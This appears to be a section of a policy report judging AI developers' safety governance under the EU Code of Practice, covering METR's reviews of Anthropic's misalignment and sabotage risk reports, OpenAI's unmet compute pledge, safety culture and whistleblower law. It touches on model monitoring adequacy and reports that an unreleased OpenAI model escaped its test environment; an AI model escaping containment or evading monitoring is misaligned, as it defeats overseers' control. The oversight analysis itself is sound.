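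Outside reviewers have begun to look beyond released models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. All four companies took part, which weakens the argument that commercial secrecy rules out such work. But this was a one-off pilot rather than a standing arrangement, and under the Code someone should be responsible for assurance.

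### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the best source on how outside assurance might work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It concludes that the risk is low, up from "very low" in the previous report. It bases this on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment would very likely have been noticed.

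Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

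The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

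Jurkovic and colleagues in effect accepted the conclusion that the risk was low but doubted the method used to reach it. A board needs to hear this kind of finding, because directors who learned only that the risk was low might assume that the process for measuring it was sound. Doubts about the method will matter more as models become more capable.

The review goes well beyond a model test because it examines whether Anthropic's reasoning and methods are adequate. But it meets only part of the assurance duty, because it covers one section of one report and the reviewers could not check the company's account against logs or interviews. In auditors' terms, that is limited assurance at most. METR had better evidence a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). According to Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic also provided written answers, interviews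 and responses to a checklist of assumptions for that review.

The veto is a problem even though Anthropic didn't use it, because a reviewer who knows that the client can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked. When outsiders test models already on the market, the Code normally doesn't let a company's disclosure procedure delay or block publication for more than 30 business days. That rule doesn't cover reviews of a risk report, but it is a sensible standard for them.

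It is also unclear how such a review would give the board assurance. Anthropic's directors can read what METR publishes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review. But the Code's presumption requires a particular party to be responsible for giving the board assurance.

Good auditors also follow up on problems, and METR has done some of this. In March 2026 it published its review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It then reviewed a revised version sent by Anthropic, and promised a further review if the public version differed in ways that affected its opinion.

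### What closer access changed

Anthropic has since given METR much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require some redactions.

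The first results came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Access to the private report helped METR see how uncertain Anthropic was about how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic said it was plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

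The public still can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions seriously limit public accountability, but they needn't weaken assurance under the Code, which goes to the board. Anthropic has no competitive reason to withhold the evidence from its own directors, so METR could give them its full findings.

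Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators are narrower, at least on equity. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

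Gyges's best point is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. METR can satisfy Measure 8.1 without the power to stop Anthropic's releases, because assurance doesn't require that power. But an auditor is poorly placed to report on executives who can dismiss it. It could reduce this problem if the board or the trust, rather than the executives, appointed METR and had to consent before anyone ended the arrangement.

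A different objection is that AI safety isn't ready for auditors. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that can be cleanly verified, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Anthropic's eight claims have a clear structure, but a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely" is hard to verify. Cotra's argument is strong against any auditor who certifies that a model is safe, but much weaker against audits that check what a company did, such as whether the right executives approved a release or whether a filter was running.

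Embedded evaluators could do that work. Gyges quotes the September proposal that preceded the arrangement, in which Anthropic's chief executive wanted the evaluators to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". METR's reviews so far have focused on the level of risk and the reasoning behind it.

In late 2026, Anthropic's written commitments still only partly meet the assurance duty. Its external assurance is stronger than in July 2025, but its safety policy doesn't make an internal auditor or an equivalent party responsible for reporting to the board on the whole risk process. Anthropic could fix this by appointing a head of internal audit who reports to the directors and engages METR as an outside specialist, much as Gomez and colleagues recommend.

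## Checking resources and safety culture

An internal auditor can only report on what they have the time, skill and permission to examine, and everyone else with a responsibility under Measure 8.1 faces the same limits. Measure 8.2 therefore covers these people's resources, and Measure 8.3 covers the culture they work in.

Resources and safety culture are harder to judge from published text than the division of roles. For example, readers can't tell from a framework that establishes a risk officer whether the officer has enough staff. Neither measure has a presumption of fulfilment, and the European Commission's study covers both in less depth than Measure 8.1.

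### What counts as enough

Measure 8.2 makes the management bodies responsible for overseeing how the company allocates resources, so a generous safety budget isn't enough by itself. If the head of research sets the budget and neither the board nor the senior executives as a group ever look at it, the company hasn't met this duty.

The resources must be appropriate for the risk from the company's models, so spending more than a competitor is little evidence that they are adequate. The management body has to reassess them as capabilities grow, because a budget that suited last year's model may be too small for one that can break into computer systems by itself.

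The resources also have to reach everyone who holds one of the responsibilities. A company could fund its evaluation team well and still leave its board committee without an adviser who can explain the results. Under Commitment 9, signatories separately promise to provide resources for tracking and reporting serious incidents.

The figures that are easiest to publish don't settle whether resources are adequate:

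| Resource | Easy to publish | Evidence that would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Size of the "safety team" | How many people hold the four responsibilities, how much of their time this work gets, and which tests they couldn't finish |
| Money | Annual safety budget | What the company approved, what it spent, and who could cut the budget during the year |
| Information and knowledge | A right to see test results | Which records each person can open, how soon results arrive, and which requests the company refused |
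| Computing power | A percentage | Processor time requested, granted and refused, the type of chip, and the total behind the percentage |

Headcounts are especially hard to interpret because "safety" staff can include people who moderate content, study hypothetical future systems or write policy papers. Most of them may have no part in assessing the company's current models.

An outsider would also need evidence that the management body saw these figures and acted on them. Board minutes could show this, and the AI Office can ask a signatory for its records of key decisions.

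### What the companies disclose

Of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic's has the clearest relevant text. It requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee how the company carries out its policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources" (quoted in Stelling et al.). The 2026 policy also gives the officer a duty concerning resources.

This makes one person answerable if the money or staff run short. But the policy doesn't explain how to tell whether resources are sufficient, and an officer is not a management body. There is also a conflict of interest, because the officer appears to run research, which competes with safety testing for the same chips. Anthropic could address this by having the officer report the allocation to the board each year, with a list of the requests the company turned down.

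Anthropic is more specific about access to information. It promises to share the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, though these may not include everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1.

OpenAI's best evidence that it commits resources is the nonprofit's right, under the 2025 agreement with California, to use the company's staff, research and models. This right supports only the people who oversee risk and guarantees nothing to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's earlier promise, in July 2025, was narrower and covered only its board committee's access to reports and information.

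Stelling and colleagues quote nothing similar from the other frameworks. The closest is Nvidia's reference to risk management teams with the "authority and expertise to intervene", which concerns their powers and skills more than their budgets. None of the headings used to score governance concerns resources, so Stelling and colleagues may have left out a relevant sentence from another framework.

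Anthropic therefore partly met the resource duty on paper in July 2025, and it still does. OpenAI moved from "not shown" to "partly met on paper" with the California agreement. The other developers' verdict is "not shown", but this is a weaker finding than the same verdict on assurance, because Stelling and colleagues looked for an assurance commitment and didn't find one.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

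Even a numerical resource promise can be impossible to check. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team meant to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, led it with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute means computing power) to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. The pledge predates the Code by two years, and the Superalignment team did research and wouldn't necessarily have held any responsibility under Measure 8.1. But safety testers depend on the same chips, and a company could make them a similar pledge.

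The wording fixes the base at July 2023 but leaves unclear whether "secured" compute included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. It sets a four-year period but not how much compute would arrive each year. The recipient is also uncertain, because OpenAI described the team as its main research bet but dedicated the compute to the problem and expected many teams to contribute. It could therefore have counted other teams' work towards the 20%.

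The team apparently didn't know what the pledge meant. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024), nobody told the team how to calculate the amount, which could have been 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

Suppose, for example, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023 and its total capacity then doubled annually, giving 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over the four years. These numbers are invented, but the proportions follow from the wording.

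| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 base each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 base each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 2% of the 2023 base for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.3% |

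The most generous interpretation gives 15 times as much compute as the least generous. OpenAI's words "secured to date" rule out the most generous one, although a reader would probably infer it from a headline about "20% of its computing power". The faster a company grows, the smaller a pledge with a fixed base becomes as a share of its work.

### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after about ten months. Kahn's half-dozen sources all said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and teams could ask for extra capacity in between. The sources said leaders routinely refused this team's requests.

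The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Leike complained publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources agreed that there was a shortfall but disagreed about its timing, which affects the explanation for it. Five said it got worse after the failed attempt to remove the chief executive in November 2023, while one said it had been there from the start.

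A later, more precise estimate comes from a 2026 New Yorker investigation, as summarised by the technology newsletter Tech Brew. The investigation found that the team got only around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. The summary doesn't specify what the percentage is of, so the exact figure is less certain than the shortfall.

If the team got 1–2% of the 2023 base, OpenAI fell far short of both 20% and 5% a year. But it would still have been on schedule if the pledge allowed most of the compute to be delivered in the fourth year. So even someone who knew what the team had received could not have proved a breach from the pledge's wording alone. By disbanding the team, OpenAI removed the most obvious recipient of the remaining compute.

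The age of the hardware matters too. If a company with 100 chips gives its safety team the 20 oldest, and each does a third as much work as each of the other 80, the team has 20% of the chips but less than 8% of the computing power.

The refusals also show why Measure 8.2 involves the management body. According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team that it couldn't have the extra capacity, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The sources also said that only Sutskever had enough influence to argue successfully for the team's share. A safety team that depends on one person's influence for its budget can lose that budget when the person leaves. A quarterly report on requests and refusals would have shown the problem to a board committee, whose members had no competing use for the chips.

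For outsiders to be able to check a pledge of computing power, a company would need to set a quarterly minimum in processor time, adjusted for chip type, name the team that receives it, and have an auditor publish the result. A company that thinks the total would reveal too much to competitors could publish only the percentage and show the auditor the rest.

### OpenAI's spending in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI said it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers.

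Again, the amount depends on what the percentage is measured against. If the system covers a tenth of OpenAI's computing, the extra computing is 2% of the company's total, and if it covers half, 10%. The figure isn't evidence that OpenAI has now delivered the share of computing it promised in 2023, because monitoring the company's own models is different work from research into controlling future ones.

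It is still better evidence than the 2023 pledge, because it describes a system already in use. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and tested them with attacks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes this as a shift of resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Measure 8.2 calls for adding resources when the risk turns out to be higher. The 20% figure doesn't show whether OpenAI's board oversaw the change.

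Like compute figures, staff numbers can mislead. Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in court about learning at the end of 2024 that the company would dissolve its AGI Readiness Team, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Team members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell saw no opening to do the same work and left. When people do move to other teams, a company's headcount may barely change even though the work has stopped.

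### The culture indicators are examples

The seven indicators in Measure 8.3 are examples joined by "and/or", so a company can comply without running staff surveys. It might also show all seven and still fall short, for instance if its leaders explain the framework at every staff meeting but promote whoever releases products fastest.

Three of the indicators concern reporting channels, whistleblower policies and retaliation. The other four differ in how much a company can prove:

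| Indicator | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders communicate the framework | A statement of values in the introduction | Regular briefings, and staff who can explain when a model needs stronger safeguards |
| Staff can challenge decisions | An invitation to give feedback | Written replies to objections, and cases where an objection changed a decision |
| Assessors have suitable incentives and independence | A promise of objectivity | Rules on bonuses and promotion, and a manager with no stake in the release |
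| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns | A statement that the company runs surveys | The questions, response rates and results over several years |

The most useful advice on challenging decisions is to involve legal, compliance and risk staff from the start of design, as the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends. An objection is much easier to accept during design than in the week before a launch. The profile also recommends policies to reduce groupthink through "effective challenge", using methods such as audits or simulated attacks on the model.

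People also need to see the evidence before they can question a decision. OpenAI lets employees request summaries of its test results, and Anthropic shares summaries with its staff. Anthropic goes further by sending comments on its Risk Reports to the board. None of these practices requires decision-makers to explain why they rejected an objection, and adding that requirement would be a simple improvement.

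Incentives are the hardest of the four to judge from outside. The passages that Stelling and colleagues cite for their culture scores don't mention pay or promotion. An evaluator has a reason to interpret a doubtful result generously if their bonus depends on a launch date or their promotion depends on the head of product. Many staff at AI startups own shares in the company, so no bonus scheme can remove the conflict completely. A company can still keep launch targets out of evaluators' bonuses and have someone outside research and product write their performance reviews.

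Microsoft's executives must consider whether staff tested a model in good faith, which gives those staff a reason to test it rigorously.

### What earned the culture scores

Stelling and colleagues scored "tone from the top" separately from risk culture in general. On risk culture, eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. The three highest scores rewarded quite different commitments:

- Nvidia scored 75% for building risk awareness into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers, interviewing engineering teams about early signs of risk, and running regular safety drills.
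- xAI scored 50% for a possible survey of employees' views on important future developments in AI.
- Anthropic scored 50% for mandatory, periodic training in information security.

Nvidia's practices come closest to a safety culture in the ordinary sense, because they involve people throughout the company and its drills can reveal that nobody understands a plan. Nvidia hasn't signed the Code, but signatories could adopt the same practices.

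xAI's survey fits the Code poorly. The relevant indicator asks whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework. A survey about future developments would collect forecasts, which may help xAI identify risks but wouldn't show whether an engineer who had found one would mention it. xAI hasn't definitely committed to running the survey either.

Anthropic's training is specific but narrow. It deals more with threats to the company's systems than with the dangers of its models, and learning to spot a phishing email doesn't necessarily make an employee more willing to question a release.

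For tone from the top, Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon each scored 50%, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10%. The scores depend on what the companies' frameworks declare about the seriousness of AI risk. Amazon, for example, got credit for stating publicly that it aims not to expose capabilities that could create severe risks. The Code's example is of leaders clearly communicating the framework to their own staff, and a high score doesn't show that they have done this.

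### Can outsiders judge culture at all?

This text may not reveal a company's culture, because a company can write that it takes safety seriously whether or not it does. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* notes that leaders' commitment and incentives often affect how risk policies operate in practice. Two companies with identical frameworks could therefore behave very differently.

Financial supervisors have faced the same problem since the crisis of 2007–2008. Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* collects views from people in that field. Contributors say culture has no agreed definition, and one says the prevailing view is that nobody can measure it. Another says that discussions have relied on self-assessment, surveys of sentiment and reputation, and that supervisors find it easier to recognise bad culture than to define good culture. Firms then tend to treat culture as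 window-dressing to satisfy the supervisor.

A former official of the Monetary Authority of Singapore adds that firms resisted even careful assessments because they considered them subjective. The AI Office could meet the same resistance if it tried to fine a developer for poor risk culture, particularly because the Code's indicators are only examples.

Surveys answer part of the objection, because they collect evidence from people other than the leadership. But a company-wide average can hide problems among the staff who assess risk. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, of whom 25 assess dangerous capabilities. If all 25 are afraid to raise concerns and everyone else is comfortable, the survey will still show that 97.5% of staff are comfortable. Publishing results for each team would reveal the problem, but in a small team it could also reveal who gave which answer. An outside firm could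 run the survey and show the board the combined results for risk staff, in a group large enough to keep individual answers anonymous.

Staff may also give the answers they think their managers want, so some of the supervisors prefer to look at behaviour. One concentrates on incentives, because they shape behaviour, which eventually becomes the culture. A former official of FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, asked how firms communicated about new opportunities, how they held people to account, and how they responded when things went wrong, "especially with their most successful people". The former official considers the response to failure the most important sign.

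Such a test would suit AI developers. If a celebrated researcher skips a required evaluation to meet a deadline, the rest of the staff will learn more from the company's reaction than from its framework. But the test can be used only after something has gone wrong, and another contributor warns against attributing every failure to culture in hindsight.

The objection is therefore right about what a framework can prove, but it doesn't make the text useless. A company that commits to an annual survey and shows the board the results has given outsiders something to ask about a year later. A company that merely declares its commitment to safety has not. The verdicts on culture give credit only for commitments of this more definite kind:

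| Developer | Resources, July 2025 | Resources, late 2026 | Culture apart from whistleblowing, both dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly met on paper | Partly met on paper | Partly met on paper |
| OpenAI | Not shown | Partly met on paper | Partly met on paper |
| Microsoft | Not shown | Not shown | Partly met on paper |
| Google DeepMind | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Amazon | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
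| Meta | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| xAI | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Mistral AI | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Anthropic and OpenAI get partial credit for culture because they give staff access to evidence and some way to review or comment on decisions about risk. Microsoft gets partial credit for requiring good-faith testing. xAI gets none despite its 50% scores, because its survey is optional and covers the wrong subject. Its promises to protect whistleblowers are much more definite.

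## Checking protection for staff who raise concerns

An employee may be the first to notice that a company has skipped a test its framework requires, or that a manager has played down a test result. If the employee raises the problem and nobody inside the company acts, they can stay quiet or become a whistleblower, a person who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned about at work. Boards, auditors and the AI Office need whistleblowers because executives control most of the other information these bodies receive.

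### How a commitment became an example

Measure 8.3 gives working reporting channels, a yearly notice of the whistleblower policy and non-retaliation only as examples of a healthy risk culture, so a signatory doesn't breach the Code just by lacking one of them.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, four months before the final text, gave non-retaliation a firmer place by making it its own commitment (II.13), separate from the one on dividing responsibility for risk. Signatories would have promised not to retaliate against any worker who gave information about systemic risks to the AI Office or, as appropriate, to national authorities. They would also have told workers at least once a year about an AI Office mailbox for such reports, if one existed.

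The change between the draft and the final Code affects what the AI Office has to show. If a signatory dismissed an engineer for sending the Office a test result, the dismissal would have broken a commitment under the draft, whereas under the final Code the Office has to argue that it shows a failure to promote a healthy risk culture. The company can then point to its staff surveys and briefings. That defence ought to fail if the reason for the dismissal is clear, since punishing people for informing the regulator is incompatible with a healthy risk culture. But companies usually give a different reason, and the weaker wording then helps them.

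The yearly notice changed too, and now covers the company's own whistleblower policy instead of the AI Office's mailbox. An employee could read it every year without learning that they can report to the AI Office. This matters less in the EU, where separate law requires companies with internal channels to explain how staff can report to the authorities.

Staff outside the EU lost the most from the change to the draft. National law in the EU bans retaliation regardless of the Code, but an engineer in San Francisco can't rely on that law. Under the draft, the engineer's employer would at least have had an explicit duty to the AI Office. Neither version gives the engineer a personal right to compensation.

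### Whom the Code's wording protects

The final indicator protects "any person" who acquired the information through work for the signatory, whereas the draft protected "any worker". The new wording clearly includes contractors and probably includes outside evaluators. It doesn't mention colleagues who helped the whistleblower, although a company could punish them too.

The person must give the information to "competent authorities", which the Code doesn't define. The AI Office is surely one, since it enforces the Act against these companies. It is doubtful that California's attorney general counts, because EU texts normally use the phrase for European bodies.

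It is also unclear whether the indicator protects someone who goes to a newspaper. It covers people "publishing or providing information" to the authorities, and "to the authorities" could apply to both verbs or only to "providing". People don't normally publish something to an authority, and the March draft mentioned only "providing", so the drafters presumably meant "publishing" to add something. But if "publishing" stands alone, the indicator would protect an employee who put sensitive details online without trying any authority first, which goes further than EU law does. A cautious company would avoid retaliating under either reading.

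The indicator's explicit ban on retaliation covers only people who raise concerns outside the company. Under a separate indicator, companies should act appropriately on internal reports, which implies that they should not punish the people who make them.

Under the indicator, the person needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, and doesn't have to show that the company broke a law. This makes the indicator broader than most whistleblower laws, which protect reports of illegal conduct. It also covers a broad range of retaliation, including negative performance reviews.

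### The Whistleblower Directive and Article 87

The main legal protection in Europe is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces, has applied the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Before then, the Directive protected someone reporting a problem at an AI company only if the problem fell within another area it covered, such as product safety or data protection. A recital in the Code confirms that Measure 8.3 leaves all these obligations in place.

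Koivula and Koch explain in their guide that the Directive protects employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and shows a breach. They remain protected even if an investigation finds no breach.

Companies with 50 or more employees must have an internal channel. They have to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A whistleblower can also go straight to a national authority. Going public carries more conditions, and the Directive protects it mainly in two situations:

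- an earlier report did not lead to proper action in time
- the person reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or a cover-up

The most useful provision for an employee requires the employer to show that a report wasn't the reason for dismissing or demoting the person who made it.

However, the Directive protects reports of breaches, not warnings about danger as such. An employee who considers a model dangerous must connect the danger to a duty in the Act, such as the Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. That duty is broad, so employees will often be able to do this. It may be harder if a company uses the model only internally, and Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from internal use. Developers often use their most capable models internally before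 releasing them, so this uncertainty could affect some of the most important warnings.

Whistleblowers may reveal trade secrets only if this is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. Unpublished test results could easily count as trade secrets, so an employee would be wise to send only the results that prove the breach.

Protection also depends on where a person works and on their employment contract. According to Koivula and Koch, the Directive covers people based in the EU, even on a foreign contract, and people elsewhere who have an EU employment contract, regardless of citizenship. It doesn't cover a researcher in San Francisco on an American contract, or most of the people who build models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind's London staff aren't covered either, since the United Kingdom has left the EU. British whistleblower law can protect them if they warn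 that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

Protection is also uneven within the EU. Every member state has adopted a law to implement the Directive, but the European Commission found in 2024 that several states needed to improve the range of reports covered and the protection against retaliation.

### The AI Office's own channel

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter pointed to these weaknesses in a July 2025 statement issued with the European Commission's final text. They named whistleblower protection as an area where legal gaps remained, and recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel. They wanted people to be able to use it anonymously, with the same rights as those who report to national authorities, including deadlines for a reply and clear rules on trade secrets and on going public.

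The European Commission opened a whistleblower channel for the AI Act at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people can send documents in any EU language, follow their report's progress and answer questions without giving their names.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff members receive all reports. The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven days, to report on the outcome within three to six months, and not to share identifying details with third parties without the whistleblower's consent. The initiative, a Berlin nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, considers this stricter than other EU-level channels. It also advised the Office on the channel's policies,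 so its assessment isn't fully independent, and it acknowledges that it can't verify the protections in practice.

People outside the EU can use the channel if they have a professional connection to a developer. They get confidentiality, but not the Directive's protection against retaliation. Confidentiality is a weak substitute in a small team. If only four people have seen a test result that later appears in a regulator's questions, their employer may be able to guess who reported it.

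PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes two other ways to complain to the AI Office: a general complaints tool and a channel for companies that build products on another developer's model. Both require a name. The general tool also excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model developers, so an employee who used it by mistake could reveal their identity in a complaint that the tool isn't meant to handle.

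### California and the rest of the United States

SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish frameworks, has also protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over them or can investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

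Staff are protected only if they warn of an extreme danger, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) criticise this threshold in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They prefer the standard in a federal bill, which would protect warnings about any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security.

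SB 53 protects more reports than this criticism suggests, because it also covers employees who report violations of the law itself. A large developer violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own published framework, so an employee can report a skipped test without showing that it could lead to a catastrophe. Another drawback of vague frameworks is that staff can safely report fewer breaches when their company has promised less.

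SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety risk, but leaves out contractors and most other staff. A software engineer who finds a serious flaw may not be covered, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. For covered employees, SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. Some companies should therefore now have a better channel than their frameworks describe.

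The US Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and Sayidali and colleagues report that the federal laws for private companies mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would also cover contractors. Congress had not passed either proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

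American employees may also be able to seek protection from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The AI Whistleblower Initiative notes that the SEC can protect people whose information shows that a company materially misled its shareholders. Reporting a false statement to investors about safety testing might qualify, but an accurate warning about a danger that the company had disclosed would not.

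These protections therefore leave out different people:

| Protection | Who can use it | What they can report | Who or what is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 8.3 of the Code | Anyone with information from work for the signatory | Systemic risks, to competent authorities and perhaps to the public | People who raise a concern only inside the company |
| Whistleblower Directive | People with a professional link to the company who are based in the EU or have an EU contract | Breaches of the AI Act and other covered EU law | Most staff of American developers |
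| AI Office channel | People anywhere with a professional link to the developer | Possible breaches of the AI Act | Legal protection against retaliation, which has to come from elsewhere |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | Contractors and most other staff |

### How OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged criticism

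A company with a good whistleblower policy can still use a contract to keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. The Information describes this as an under-the-radar policy. Such an agreement goes further than a confidentiality agreement because it can prohibit criticism based entirely on public information.

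Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, refused to sign the agreement. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it would have lasted for life, and refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk.

A ban on retaliation would not have solved this problem, because retaliation follows a report, and Kokotajlo stood to lose the money for declining to promise silence, before reporting anything. The agreement also applied after people left, when they no longer had a job to lose and might otherwise have spoken most freely. Outsiders might also have mistaken former employees' silence for a lack of complaints.

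After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers, said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and released former employees from their agreements unless the promise had been mutual. Whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate. In October 2024, OpenAI published its whistleblower policy, the Raising Concerns Policy.

The dispute also led to a wider complaint in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. The AI Act and SB 53 have since turned some of those risks into possible breaches of law, but their argument about whistleblower laws still applies to those that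 no legal duty covers.

The Directive and SB 53 both stop companies from using contracts to block the reports these laws protect, but neither gives a former employee in California a general right to criticise a company in public. A specific promise about contracts is therefore valuable. In July 2025, Anthropic's framework committed the company not to use non-disparagement terms that might deter current staff, former staff or job applicants from publicly voicing safety concerns about the company. According to Stelling and colleagues, no other company's framework had such a commitment.

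### What the companies promise their staff

A company meets this part of Measure 8.3 on paper if its public texts give staff a channel for concerns about model risk or the framework, ban retaliation, and protect reports to the authorities. Stelling and colleagues used a somewhat different test for "speak-up culture" and looked only at the frameworks. They gave Anthropic and G42 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. They count eight companies at 10% or lower, but they scored only seven companies besides these five.

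In July 2025, Anthropic's staff could anonymously report possible breaches of its safety policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promised a reporting policy that would protect them from retaliation and send complaints about the officer's own conduct to one or more directors. That exception matters because the officer approves releases, so a report that a release broke the rules will often be about the officer's own decision. Under the 2026 version, staff can also raise concerns with at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer.

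Anthropic's 2025 framework didn't clearly protect reports to regulators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that, according to Anthropic's survey answers, its separate whistleblower policy did cover external reporting. Anthropic had not published that policy as of November 2025 but has since done so. On paper, it therefore went from partly meeting this duty to meeting it.

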